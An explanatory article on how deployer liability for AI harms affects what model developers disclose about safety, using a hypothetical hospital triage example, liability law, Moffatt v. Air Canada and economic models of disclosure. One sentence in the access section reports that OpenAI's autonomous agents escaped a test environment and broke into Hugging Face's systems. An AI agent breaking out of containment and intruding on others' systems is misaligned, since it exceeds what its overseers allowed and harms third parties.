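# How deployer liability shapes what AI developers disclose about model safety

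## Developers, deployers and who answers for harm

Deployer liability is a rule or practice that makes the organisation using an AI system, rather than the company that trained the model, legally liable for harm the system causes. The deployer might be a hospital that sorts patients with a chatbot, an employer that screens job applications or a bank that scores borrowers. It has usually bought the system from another firm and knows less about the risks than the seller does, an imbalance economists call information asymmetry. Having to pay for harm gives the deployer a reason to prevent it. The rule may also affect what the seller of a model tells buyers about its dangers.

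### From the developer to the patient

An AI system used in a hospital is rarely the product of one firm. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) treat the industry as a network in which one organisation is upstream of another if its inputs make the other's AI work possible. Starting from 36 large model providers, they searched about 13,000 public documents and found links among about 9,700 organisations.

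Four parties matter for liability. The developer trains a model and supplies it to others. The application vendor, which EU law calls a downstream provider, builds a product on the model. The deployer uses the product in its own work and answers to the people affected. Those people are the fourth party, and they seldom have any say in which system is used.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
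|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's internals, its training data, internal test results | The model, its built-in safeguards, the version on offer |
| Application vendor | Its own software, the instructions it gives the model, the model's outputs | The product around the model, including filters and reference documents |
| Deployer | Records of use, and what happened to the people it serves | Who uses the system, for which tasks, and with what human checks |
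| Person affected | The answer or decision, seldom the reasons | Very little, beyond complaining or suing |

Real supply chains are more complicated. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, gives the example of a British hospital that buys a tool for finding cancer in lung X-rays. The tool's maker has bought a speech-recognition model from another company so that doctors can dictate comments into the report. An error in that model would pass through the toolmaker and the hospital before it affected a patient. One firm can also hold several positions in the chain. Cen and colleagues note that OpenAI develops models and also deploys its own chatbot.

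Developers and deployers each know most about what they control. Teichmann (2026) observes in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* that developers control a model's design and training data and can foresee its general weaknesses, while deployers control the setting in which people use it. Firms that retrain a model for a special purpose don't fit neatly into either group. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that these firms may lack the access they need to find the risks they have added, and that the original developer cannot foresee every modification.

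*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why an organisation at the end of the supply chain may not know of a risk created further up. A supplier may withhold what it knows for commercial reasons, it may not know that it has created a risk, or the risk may arise only when several firms' components are used together. More candour from suppliers would solve the first problem but do little for the other two, which require testing, some of it where the system will run.

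### Why a deployer cannot look inside

Most deployers use a model through an application programming interface (API), where their software sends text to the developer's computers and receives text back. The developer keeps the model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine its answers. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) work through a hypothetical case in which a financial advice firm's AI assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the logs and the instructions it gave the assistant, and it can rerun the parts it controls, but it cannot examine the model. The model's supplier can check whether someone poisoned the training data. An outside regulator sees only the inputs and outputs and has to guess at the rest.

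Developers have reasons to limit outside access to their models, including trade secrets and privacy, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). The paper notes that outsiders have used even ordinary API access to extract training data and copy models. Secrecy about training data can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Even professional auditors are often limited to the API, and their access depends on the developer's discretion, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes. A hospital buying a triage tool can hardly expect more. After OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only external investigation consisted of three researchers working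 for six days in OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the three had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

Even full access would not tell the deployer everything it would like to know, because some of it is not known to anyone. Bengio and colleagues found that researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output, and that developers cannot offer firm, quantified assurances that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

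API access is still useful. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits, varying the auditor's access to the model's internals, number of queries and computing power. More queries and computing power helped more than deeper access when estimating whether a model treats two groups differently, but access to the internals was decisive for detecting whether a developer had passed off a false response as the model's own. Both experiments used small models built for the purpose, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to a commercial system. The results suggest that a deployer with enough time and money can measure some risks without access to the internals, provided the model doesn't change during testing.

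*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published quantitative safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one that had been tested. Five documented how a customer could tie its requests to a fixed version. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, issued ten successive releases under one product name in nineteen months. Six of the nine companies had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or barred competitive uses in language broad enough to discourage it, though a ban on competitive uses does not obviously apply to a hospital testing a tool for its own patients. The study relied on public documents and standard access, and a large customer may have negotiated more in private.

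The effects of changing a model can be abrupt. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites measurements from 2023 in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% in three months, with no change of version. This is a strict test, which code can fail because of a formatting change alone, but a product that expects runnable code will still fail when that happens.

Detecting that a model service has changed is getting cheaper. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly ask a model for a single fragment of text and compare the probabilities it assigns to the possible fragments each time. At 2025 prices, hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year. They monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, mostly in models whose weights are public. But only 23% of the services they could reach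 through one large gateway returned the necessary probabilities, and the method can't identify what changed or whether the model became more dangerous.

The deployer has to test again to learn that, and testing is slow. Scientific American reported that a fairness and reliability audit of two models at Stanford took eight to ten months and 115 hours of work. Healthcare Innovation's *Experts* (2025) quotes Robert Califf, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration, as saying he did not believe any American health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. Many hospitals do check their models locally, but a local accuracy check falls well short of the validation Califf had in mind. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that 61% of 2,425 US hospitals using predictive models evaluated accuracy locally and 44% looked for bias, and well-funded systems did so more often than rural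 ones.

### Kinds of liability

Liability for harm can rest on negligence, strict liability or statute. A defendant is negligent if they injure someone by failing to take the reasonable care they owed that person. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product must pay for the injuries it causes however careful the maker was, although the injured person must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Statutory liability comes from legislation that defines the wrong and often the remedy. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act, for example, makes employers liable for discriminatory hiring. They are liable even though, as *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) notes, they often lack the training data or weights they would need to evaluate a vendor's screening algorithm.

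When several parties contribute to one injury, liability rules also determine how much the victim may collect from each. Suppose a court finds a developer 70% and a hospital 30% to blame for a patient's $50,000 injury. Under divided liability, the patient collects $35,000 from the developer and $15,000 from the hospital. Under joint liability, the patient may collect the whole $50,000 from the hospital, which must then try to recover $35,000 from the developer.

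The liability discussed so far is owed to an injured person. Regulatory duties are owed to the state, and a firm that breaches one risks a fine or an order to stop even if nobody was hurt. The EU largely handles the two in separate laws. Its AI Act places duties on firms all along the supply chain (a hospital using a high-risk system must keep the system's logs for at least six months, for instance), while the revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to the makers of defective software and components, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains. A hospital can therefore meet its regulatory duties and still owe a patient damages.

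A hospital that has compensated a patient may bring a contract claim against its vendor to recover the money, and the purchase agreement will largely decide whether it recovers any. Such an agreement can shift the final cost of an injury from one business to another without changing whom the patient may sue. Deployer liability can therefore arise because a court holds only the deployer responsible, or because the developer's terms of sale leave the deployer to pay.

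### How a deployer comes to pay

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, shows the first route at its simplest. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight. The site's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced bereavement fare if they applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-fare tickets and applied in time, but got no refund. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

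Moffatt sued only the airline and had no lawyer. The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, for which a claimant must prove a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness, reasonable reliance on the statement and a resulting loss. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer. The airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

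The question of who had built the chatbot never came up. Air Canada gave no information about the chatbot's nature, so the decision does not establish whether a language model wrote the answer. The case is a weak precedent because the sum was small and the airline failed to produce the contract terms it relied on. A better-prepared defendant might have brought evidence of careful testing. But Moffatt won on ordinary grounds, having dealt only with Air Canada and received a careless answer from it. Any dispute between the airline and a supplier would have been a separate matter.

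Medical cases will be harder. Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024) describes a hypothetical case in which a hospital sends a young man home after an algorithm finds him healthy. The algorithm did not account for his family's history of early cardiac deaths, and he dies of cardiac arrest six weeks later. The article says it is unclear who is to blame and advises hospitals to consider their own exposure.

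### A hospital group and its triage assistant

The argument from here on uses one example. A hospital group runs 100,000 consultations a year through a triage assistant, which questions patients and advises how urgently they need care. The assistant runs on a developer's model. In 4 of every 10,000 consultations the advice is seriously wrong, and each such error costs $50,000 in compensation. These figures are invented, and they are round to keep the arithmetic easy. The example includes an application vendor only where that changes the result.

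The expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its cost, summed over all uses:

100,000 × 0.0004 × $50,000 = $2.0 million a year.

That means 40 injured patients and $2.0 million in harm, or $20 per consultation. Under full deployer liability, the hospital group, not the developer, bears the full cost.

On the same numbers, the group can learn little by watching its own patients. Even reviewers who judged every case correctly would have to check about 7,500 consultations for a 95% chance of finding at least one serious error. If an unannounced update doubled the error rate, they would need more than 20,000 consultations, nearly three months of traffic, for an 80% chance of distinguishing the increase from random variation. By then the update would have harmed about nine extra patients, at a cost of about $450,000. A developer whose model served fifty such groups could gather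 as many cases in two days, provided the hospitals reported their patients' outcomes to it.

The developer is thus better placed to find and fix the fault, but in this example it pays for none of the harm. Does making the hospital pay lead the developer to build a safer model, and does it make the developer more open about the dangers it knows of?

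## Does it matter for safety which party is liable?

Economic theory suggests that safety may not depend on which party is liable. A hospital that must compensate injured patients will pay less for a model that injures more of them, so the developer bears the cost through a lower price. If prices adjust fully, the developer has the same financial reason to make its model safe whether patients sue the developer or the hospital.

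### How the price can return the loss to the developer

Suppose each triage consultation costs the developer $10, mostly for computing, and competition keeps its price close to its costs. The expected loss is $20 per consultation. A liable developer must charge $30 to cover both. If the hospital group is liable instead, the developer can charge $10, and the group must set aside another $20 for damages. The group pays $30 either way. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) calls this total the "full price", meaning the market price plus the accident losses the buyer expects to bear.

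Suppose the developer can halve the error rate by spending $600,000 a year on training and testing. The work prevents 20 injuries and saves $1 million in damages, a net gain of $400,000. It costs $6 and saves $10 per consultation, so the full price falls from $30 to $26.

A liable developer does the safety work because it avoids more in damages than it spends. If the hospital group is liable instead and can see the improvement, the developer still does the work, because the group will pay up to $10 more per consultation for the safer model and any increase above $6 leaves the developer better off. A competitor that skipped the work could charge less, but its price plus the group's expected damages would be higher.

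The result changes if the group is liable but cannot see the improvement. The group has no reason to pay more for a model that looks the same, so a developer that improved the model would lose $600,000. The developer therefore does not improve it, and 20 patients a year suffer injuries that were worth preventing.

Shavell makes the same point with restaurants. Suppose diners bear their own losses from food poisoning. If they know how risky each restaurant is, they avoid the dirty ones, and restaurants take proper precautions without the threat of a lawsuit. If diners know only the average risk, a restaurant that cleans its kitchen cannot charge more for its meals, because nobody can tell it from the others, so all of them take too little care. Making restaurants strictly liable leads them to take proper precautions even if diners know nothing about the risk.

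A hospital group that pays for a model's errors is in the same position as the diner, except that the injured person is a patient. The group may know that triage models average four serious errors in 10,000 consultations but not which developer's model makes only two, so it can't reward that developer.

### What the argument assumes

The deployer must be able to observe the risk, bargain over it and pay damages, and it must be liable for all the harm. Observing the risk is hard in the triage example. The group's reviewers would typically need about six months to recognise that the error rate had halved, even longer than they would need to recognise that it had doubled. The developer could tell the group about the improvement, but the group would need some reason to believe the developer.

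Bargaining is easiest when one buyer deals with one seller over a product made for that buyer. In his formal model, Shavell assumes that the costs of negotiating stop buyers and sellers from changing the liability rule by contract. But he notes that buyers who realise they don't know the risk might insist on a guarantee, which would in effect make the seller strictly liable.

A developer usually sells the same model to many deployers, so a worthwhile safety improvement may go unfunded even when everyone can see the risk. Suppose twenty hospital groups of the same size use the triage model, and halving its errors now means retraining it for $5 million. The retraining would save each group $1 million, or $20 million altogether, but no single group will pay $5 million to save $1 million. If each paid $250,000, the retraining would go ahead and every group would come out $750,000 ahead. But a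 group that refused to contribute would still get the safer model if the others covered the cost, so each has a reason to wait for the others to pay, which economists call free-riding.

The developer could solve the problem by raising its price to everyone. It needs to collect only $5 million of the $20 million benefit to break even, but it has already spent the $5 million when it negotiates the new fees. If the groups bargain hard enough that it keeps only a fifth of the benefit, it collects $4 million and loses $1 million.

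Liability would give the developer a stronger reason to retrain. If its fees were fixed, a developer that owed damages to the patients of all twenty groups would spend the $5 million on retraining to avoid paying $20 million. If the groups could reopen the fees and demand a share of the savings, the developer would have less reason to retrain.

The deployer's ability to pay matters because a firm cannot lose more than it has. The basic theory in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) assumes that injurers can pay for the losses they cause. Suppose the hospital group's reserves and insurance could cover only $1.0 million a year. It would pay about that much with the present model and only slightly less with the improved one. The improvement would save the group almost nothing, so the group would pay almost nothing extra for it. Shifting liability to a developer with larger reserves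 would restore the incentive to improve the model, but shifting it to a start-up with twenty hospital customers could weaken that incentive further.

The last condition fails whenever injured people go uncompensated. If only half of the injured patients recover damages, the group's expected payments are $1.0 million, and halving the errors saves it $500,000. That is less than the $600,000 the work costs, so the developer doesn't do it even if the improvement is fully visible. In this example, the improvement pays for itself only if patients recover at least 60% of their losses. Making the developer liable would not help if the same patients failed to claim from it. Who is liable matters here only if patients can recover more from one party than from the other.

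*Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (2015) describes an argument by Polinsky and Shavell that firms should be liable only for harm to third parties, since the price buyers will pay already reflects the harm they expect to suffer themselves. It also reports an objection from Goldberg and Zipursky that the two groups can be hard to separate, as when a smoker's family breathes the smoke. A patient has no part in the sale of a triage model, so on Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning the patient's harm affects the price only to the extent that the hospital has to pay for it.

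### Precautions by one party and by both

The discussion so far has assumed that only the developer can make the system safer. Shavell (2002) begins with accidents of this type, where only the injurer can reduce the risk, and looks for the level of care that minimises the cost of care plus expected accident losses. In his example, an accident causes a loss of 100 and has a 15% chance of happening if the injurer takes no care. Spending 3 on care lowers the chance to 10%, and spending 6 lowers it to 8%. The totals are 15, 13 and 14, so spending 3 is best, even though spending 6 would prevent more accidents.

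A strictly liable injurer chooses the middle level because it bears both costs. A negligence rule leads to the same choice if courts set the standard at that level, since an injurer who meets it owes nothing. But courts can enforce only the precautions they can assess. Shavell's 1980 article gives the example of research into safety technology. If courts leave the scale of a firm's research out of the negligence standard, the firm will do too little of it. This is a serious weakness in a negligence rule for AI developers, since much of the work that makes a model safer is such research.

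Shavell then lets the victim take precautions too. The same accident now has a 15% chance if neither party takes care, 12% if the victim spends 2, 10% if the injurer spends 3, and 6% if both do. Adding precautions to expected accident losses gives total costs of 15, 14, 13 and 11, so both should take care. Only the victim does so when there is no liability, and only the injurer does under strict liability, because a victim who expects full compensation has no financial reason to avoid the accident.

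Hospitals can also take precautions. Suppose the group could pay nurses $150,000 a year to review some of the assistant's advice, and the nurses would catch a quarter of the serious errors before anyone was harmed.

| Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Hospital group only | $150,000 | $1.5 million | $1.65 million |
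| Developer only | $600,000 | $1.0 million | $1.6 million |
| Both | $750,000 | $750,000 | $1.5 million |

If the hospital group is liable and cannot see the developer's work, only the nurses' review takes place, and the total is $1.65 million. If the developer is liable for everything and cannot tell which hospitals review the advice, only the developer acts, and the total is $1.6 million. In both cases, the party that isn't liable does nothing because the liable party can't see its effort. If the review were cheaper or more effective, the total would be lower with the hospital group liable.

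A rule can also make one party's liability depend on what it did. Suppose the developer is liable if it skipped the training and testing, and the hospital is liable otherwise. The developer trains and tests the model to avoid liability. The hospital is left with an expected loss of $1.0 million, and it pays for the nurses because they save it $250,000. The total is $1.5 million, the lowest in the table. Shavell finds that negligence rules of this kind, including rules that divide damages by shares of fault, lead both sides to take proper care if courts set the standards correctly. To set the standard for the developer correctly, a court would need to know what the developer could have done to the model, what it would have cost and how many errors it would have prevented.

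Negligence rules also leave some harm that neither business pays for. If careful hospitals and careful developers owe nothing, patients bear the remaining $750,000, and neither business counts that loss when deciding how many consultations to run through the assistant. In an example from Shavell, a person's first four outings are worth 40, 20, 9 and 2 to that person, and each one costs 3 in precautions and causes an expected loss of 10 to others. Someone who must pay for the losses stops after two outings. Under a negligence rule, the person takes the precautions, owes nothing and goes out a third time, although that outing is worth 9 and costs society 13.

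### When physicians are liable for an algorithm's errors

*AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) examines how users' liability affects the design of a medical algorithm. It models a US rule against discrimination in health care that applies to those who use clinical algorithms but generally not to the firms that supply them. The model has two groups of patients, and the firm must spend more to make its algorithm accurate for the disadvantaged group, for instance because there is less data about those patients.

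The firm first decides how accurate the algorithm will be for each group, and whether to make it equally accurate for both. The physician then sees a patient who needs one of two treatments and has some initial belief about which is right. She decides whether to consult the algorithm, and the firm earns a fee each time she does. If she consults it, she receives a recommendation and decides whether to follow it. The patient's outcome comes last. The physician faces a liability cost if she followed a recommendation that turned out to be wrong for a patient in the disadvantaged group, and the algorithm is less accurate for that group.

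A physician who is already confident has little use for the algorithm, so she consults it only when she is unsure. Liability narrows the range of cases in which consulting it seems worthwhile. If the benefit of the right treatment is 1, the share of disadvantaged patients for whom she uses the algorithm is

2*ρ* − 1 − 2(1 − *ρ*)*L* − 2*k*,

where *ρ* is the algorithm's accuracy for that group, *L* is the liability cost multiplied by the weight she gives it, and *k* is the net cost of a consultation. The term with *L* is the deterrent. It shrinks as accuracy improves, because a more accurate algorithm is less likely to lead her into a costly mistake.

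The firm wants her to use the algorithm, so it responds to liability by improving it. If the two groups are the same size and the algorithm's accuracy is unequal, the firm's best choice for the disadvantaged group is

*ρ* = ½ + *f*(1 + *L*)/*κ*,

where *f* is the fee per use and *κ* measures how expensive accuracy is for that group. At low levels of liability the deterrent outweighs the improvement, and use falls. At higher levels each further increase in liability buys a larger gain in use, and use starts to rise. Beyond some point the firm prefers to offer an algorithm that is equally accurate for both groups, which removes this liability altogether.

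The size of each effect depends on the parameter values. The table applies the paper's formulas to an invented case with a fee of 0.45, a net consultation cost of 0.02, and accuracy costs of 1 for the advantaged group and 2 for the disadvantaged group.

| Liability (*L*) | Accuracy, advantaged | Accuracy, disadvantaged | Use, advantaged | Use, disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 72.5% | 86% | 41.0% |
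| 0.11 | 95% | 75.0% | 86% | 40.4% |
| Just under 0.145 | 95% | 75.8% | 86% | 40.5% |
| Above 0.145 | 80% | 80% | 56% | 56% |

In this case, use for disadvantaged patients barely changes until the firm switches design. Had the firm left its algorithm alone, use would have fallen from 41% to about 33% by just before the switch. Most of the benefit to the disadvantaged group comes from the switch, which lowers accuracy for the advantaged group by 15 points. Use falls and then rises only when the fee is in a middle range. If the fee is low, use falls until the firm switches design or stops serving the disadvantaged group, and if it is high, use rises from the start.

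The price mechanism appears in an extension where the firm sets the fee that patients pay. As liability rises from a low level, the firm cuts its fee and shifts investment towards accuracy for the disadvantaged group. It later raises the fee as the algorithm improves and use recovers. But liability does not guarantee better care. Physicians in the model may earn money each time they use the algorithm, so they may use it too often, and the paper finds that a law requiring equal accuracy can leave both groups worse off.

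All of this assumes that the physician knows how accurate the algorithm is for each group. Luan and colleagues suggest that she could learn this from validation results or experience, and they say that their model leaves out uncertainty about quality. But their introduction notes that many AI medical devices reached the US market with little or no published clinical evaluation. If physicians could not see improvements, liability could still lead them to avoid the algorithm, but making it more accurate for disadvantaged patients would not persuade them to use it more. The firm would then lose that incentive to improve it. Learning from experience is slow, especially for smaller groups of patients, because the physician needs enough cases from each group to notice a difference.

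The model also leaves out malpractice claims and removes liability as soon as accuracy is equal. The paper presents this exemption as a modelling choice, because the actual rule doesn't contain one. A hospital facing ordinary negligence claims would still worry about errors in an equally accurate algorithm, so the sudden switch in design might be less attractive to its supplier.

### When one provider serves competing firms

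*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a more general version of the twenty hospitals problem. One provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it in customer-service chatbots. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety. It then negotiates a fee with each firm, each firm decides how much safety training to add, and the firms compete for customers. In the basic version of the model, only the firms pay for accidents.

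The provider and the firms both improve safety by collecting data and training the model on them. The provider's data help every firm but suit each firm's task less well than the firm's own data. If a firm collects *k* examples and the provider collects *n*, the firm in effect has *k* + *n*<sup>*ρ*</sup> examples of its own, where *ρ* is now a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the provider's data transfer. With *ρ* at one half, 10,000 of the provider's examples help the firm as much as 100 of its own. Accidents become less frequent as the total grows, though each added example helps less than the last.

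When the provider does more safety work, the firms reduce their own training by exactly the amount that work replaces. Total safety therefore stays the same until the provider does enough that the firms stop training altogether, and rises only after that. But competition encourages firms to invest in safety, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. As a result, firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profits.

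The provider may spend too little because it keeps only part of the benefit. Suppose it has half the bargaining power, charges a subscription, and its data transfer with *ρ* = 0.5. If the firms still do some training of their own, the formulas imply that the provider will collect only about a quarter of the data that would maximise combined profits. The firms would gain by jointly paying it to collect more, but they don't because each negotiates its own fee. Tsoy suggests that a subsidy to the provider, financed partly by taxing the firms, could help.

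An extension makes the provider liable too. If this liability is added to what the firms already owe, it has two opposing effects on safety. Accidents cost more in total, so preventing them is worth more. But the business also becomes less profitable, which reduces sales and therefore the return on safety spending. In the model, safety investment depends on the product of the avoidable accident costs and the margin left after costs that training can't remove. Liability for accidents that nobody can prevent reduces that margin, so it may reduce safety spending. If new liability raises the avoidable costs by half and cuts the margin by a tenth, the product rises by 35%. If it cuts the margin by two fifths instead, the product falls by 10%.

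The result is different if the law merely moves existing liability from the firms to the provider. The provider raises its access fees to cover the damages it now owes, and the firms accept the increase because their own liability has fallen by the same amount. Safety spending and profits do not change, so the irrelevance argument holds in this model. The provider still spends too little on safety, however, because each firm can bargain for a share of whatever the provider saves by preventing accidents.

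Tsoy's analysis covers small, frequent errors, not catastrophic ones. It assumes that the firms are alike and that none would go out of business without the model. It measures welfare mainly by profits and what customers gain from the product. When Tsoy adds harm to consumers that no firm pays for, the best level of safety spending can rise or fall, because safer systems are cheaper to run and attract more use, and the extra use causes some accidents.

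The finding that moving liability changes nothing also depends on the firms negotiating their fees after learning how much the provider has spent on safety. Hospitals without that knowledge would offer the same fee for a carefully trained model as for a carelessly trained one. The provider could then save money by doing less safety work, unless it had to pay the damages itself.

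## When developers disclose risks without being made to

A developer with an unusually safe model could show hospitals that it is safe by publishing its error rate. Hospitals would then suspect competitors that don't publish theirs, because they would expect any firm with good results to do so. Under certain conditions, this suspicion makes every seller disclose, a result economists call unravelling.

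Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the reasoning with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If he says there are at least six, buyers conclude there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said seven and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude the box is empty. He therefore does best to state the true number, even if it is low and he has no competitors.

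In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but cannot misreport it. The buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman reveals everything that matters to the purchase.

### How liability makes silence expensive

Suppose the triage model used so far, which costs the hospital group $2.0 million a year in damages, is the worst on the market. Other developers' models cause expected losses that range evenly from zero to $2.0 million per customer. A model is worth $4 million a year to the group before damages, so the group will pay up to $4 million minus the loss it expects. Each developer knows its own model's expected loss and can prove it at no cost.

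If nobody discloses, the group expects the average loss of $1.0 million and pays $3.0 million. A developer with a loss of $400,000 could get $3.6 million by proving it, and every other developer with a loss below $1.0 million also gains by disclosing. Once they have all disclosed, the remaining developers' losses average $1.5 million, so the group pays $2.5 million for a developer that stays silent. Developers with losses between $1.0 million and $1.5 million then gain by disclosing too. This continues until only the developer with the largest loss has nothing to gain from disclosing.

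The group lowers its price because it has to pay the damages. If patients could not sue, or if the developer had to reimburse the group for all damages, the group would lose no money from a higher error rate and could pay $4 million for any of the models. It might still ask questions out of concern for patients and its own reputation, but the developer would lose much less money by staying silent. Deployer liability gives safe developers a commercial reason to disclose, which puts pressure on the others to do the same.

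Suppose next that disclosure costs each developer *c* million dollars a year per customer, perhaps for an outside audit. Some developers now stay silent, and a short calculation shows which:

1. Safer developers gain more from disclosing, so there is a cut-off, *t*. Developers with losses below *t* disclose and those above it don't.
2. The silent developers' losses range evenly from *t* to 2, so they average (*t* + 2)/2. The group takes this amount off the price it offers a silent developer.
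3. A developer exactly at the cut-off does equally well either way. Disclosing costs it *t* in price plus *c*, and silence costs it (*t* + 2)/2. So *t* + *c* = (*t* + 2)/2.
4. Doubling both sides gives 2*t* + 2*c* = *t* + 2, and therefore *t* = 2 − 2*c*.

| Cost of disclosure (*c*) | Loss above which developers stay silent | Share silent | Average loss of silent developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2.0 million | Almost none | $2.0 million |
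| $300,000 | $1.4 million | 30% | $1.7 million |
| $600,000 | $0.8 million | 60% | $1.4 million |
| $1.0 million | $0 | All | $1.0 million |

More developers stay silent if the group expects to pay for only part of the harm. If half of the injured patients recover damages, the group cares about only half of each developer's loss. The cut-off becomes 2 − 4*c*, so a disclosure cost of $300,000 keeps 60% of developers silent instead of 30%. A law that made developers pay half the damages would weaken the pressure to disclose by the same amount, but it would also give them a direct reason to reduce errors.

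More developers also disclose when each has more customers, because the cost of an audit is spread across them. A $3 million audit costs $300,000 per customer if each developer has ten such customers. If each has fifty, the cost falls to $60,000 per customer, and only the worst 6% of developers stay silent.

### Claims that buyers can check

Unravelling depends on buyers being able to trust what sellers tell them. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can measure after the sale, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A diamond seller can promise a refund if the stated weight is wrong, but the doctor's patient has nothing definite to check.

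Some of the claims AI developers make are easier to check than others. If a developer reports a fixed version of a model's score on a public test, a customer with access can rerun the test. A claim that a model is "suitable for clinical use" is harder to check. The hospital group most wants to know how often the model will make serious errors with its own patients. Its reviewers would need about six months to check a developer's figure, and the developer might change the model in the meantime.

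A developer can also mislead buyers with true test results by choosing which ones to publish. Milgrom's full-disclosure result assumes that buyers can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also finds that when buyers can absorb only a limited number of facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones. If a developer ran 100 unrelated tests, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and published the best ten, those ten would average about 95 and all 100 would average 50. Milgrom's buyers allow for this by assuming that no unreported score is better than the worst reported one, but they must know that the other tests exist.

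Model cards are short documents that state a model's intended uses, test results and known limits. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) raises the concern that suppliers can emphasise favourable benchmarks in them and under-report safety risks or drops in performance on unfamiliar data. The paper also cites research on nutrition labels, where makers of healthier foods tended to disclose voluntarily while makers of less healthy ones often did not.

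Grossman shows that a warranty can substitute for disclosure when buyers cannot check quality but can observe failures. Suppose one developer's model causes $1.0 million in losses and another's causes $2.0 million. If both developers promise to cover all damages, either model is worth $4 million to the hospital group, which no longer needs to know which model is safer. After paying the damages, the safer developer keeps $3 million and the other keeps $2 million.

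Suppose a developer offers its model without a warranty for $2.5 million. The safer developer would not do this, since it can keep $3 million by giving the warranty. The group can therefore infer that the offer comes from the riskier developer. Without a warranty, that developer's model is worth only $2 million to the group, so the group should refuse.

Under a full warranty, as under developer liability, the developer may be unable to pay and the hospital has less reason to take precautions. Grossman's basic model avoids the problem of precautions by assuming buyers can't affect the chance of failure. He was nonetheless surprised that sellers did not offer warranties more often.

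### Whether the developer knows the risk

Apple buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, but a hospital often cannot tell whether a developer has measured a particular risk. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises the theory, which goes back to work by Dye in 1985, that buyers with this doubt cannot tell whether a silent seller is withholding information or has none.

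Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, describe how firms with bad results benefit when buyers cannot distinguish them from firms that never tested. Suppose half of the triage developers have not measured their error rates, and disclosure is free. The untested models have an average loss of $1.0 million, which lowers the average loss of the silent group. Solving for the cut-off as before, but with the untested developers included in the average, gives $1.17 million. Developers that tested and found a larger loss stay silent, and they make up 41% of those that tested. Their silence hurts the untested developers, because hospitals treat the untested models as having a loss of $1.17 million too.

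Most of the companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined publish safety results, so a hospital can reasonably be suspicious if a large developer says nothing about a common safety test. The hospital can infer less from silence about triage, because a developer that sells one model to hospitals, banks and software companies may never have measured how often the model misjudges the urgency of chest pain. The application vendor that built the triage product is more likely to have measured this, but a small vendor may not have had the money or the patient data. When a risk depends on where the model is used, hospitals will find it hard to tell whether a developer is hiding a result or has none.

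### Whether buyers distrust silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory with a simple laboratory game. A sender had private information and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then acted. The researchers also asked the players to state their beliefs, so that they could compare what senders expected receivers to do with what receivers did.

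Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. This suggests that the senders were responding sensibly to receivers who trusted them too much.

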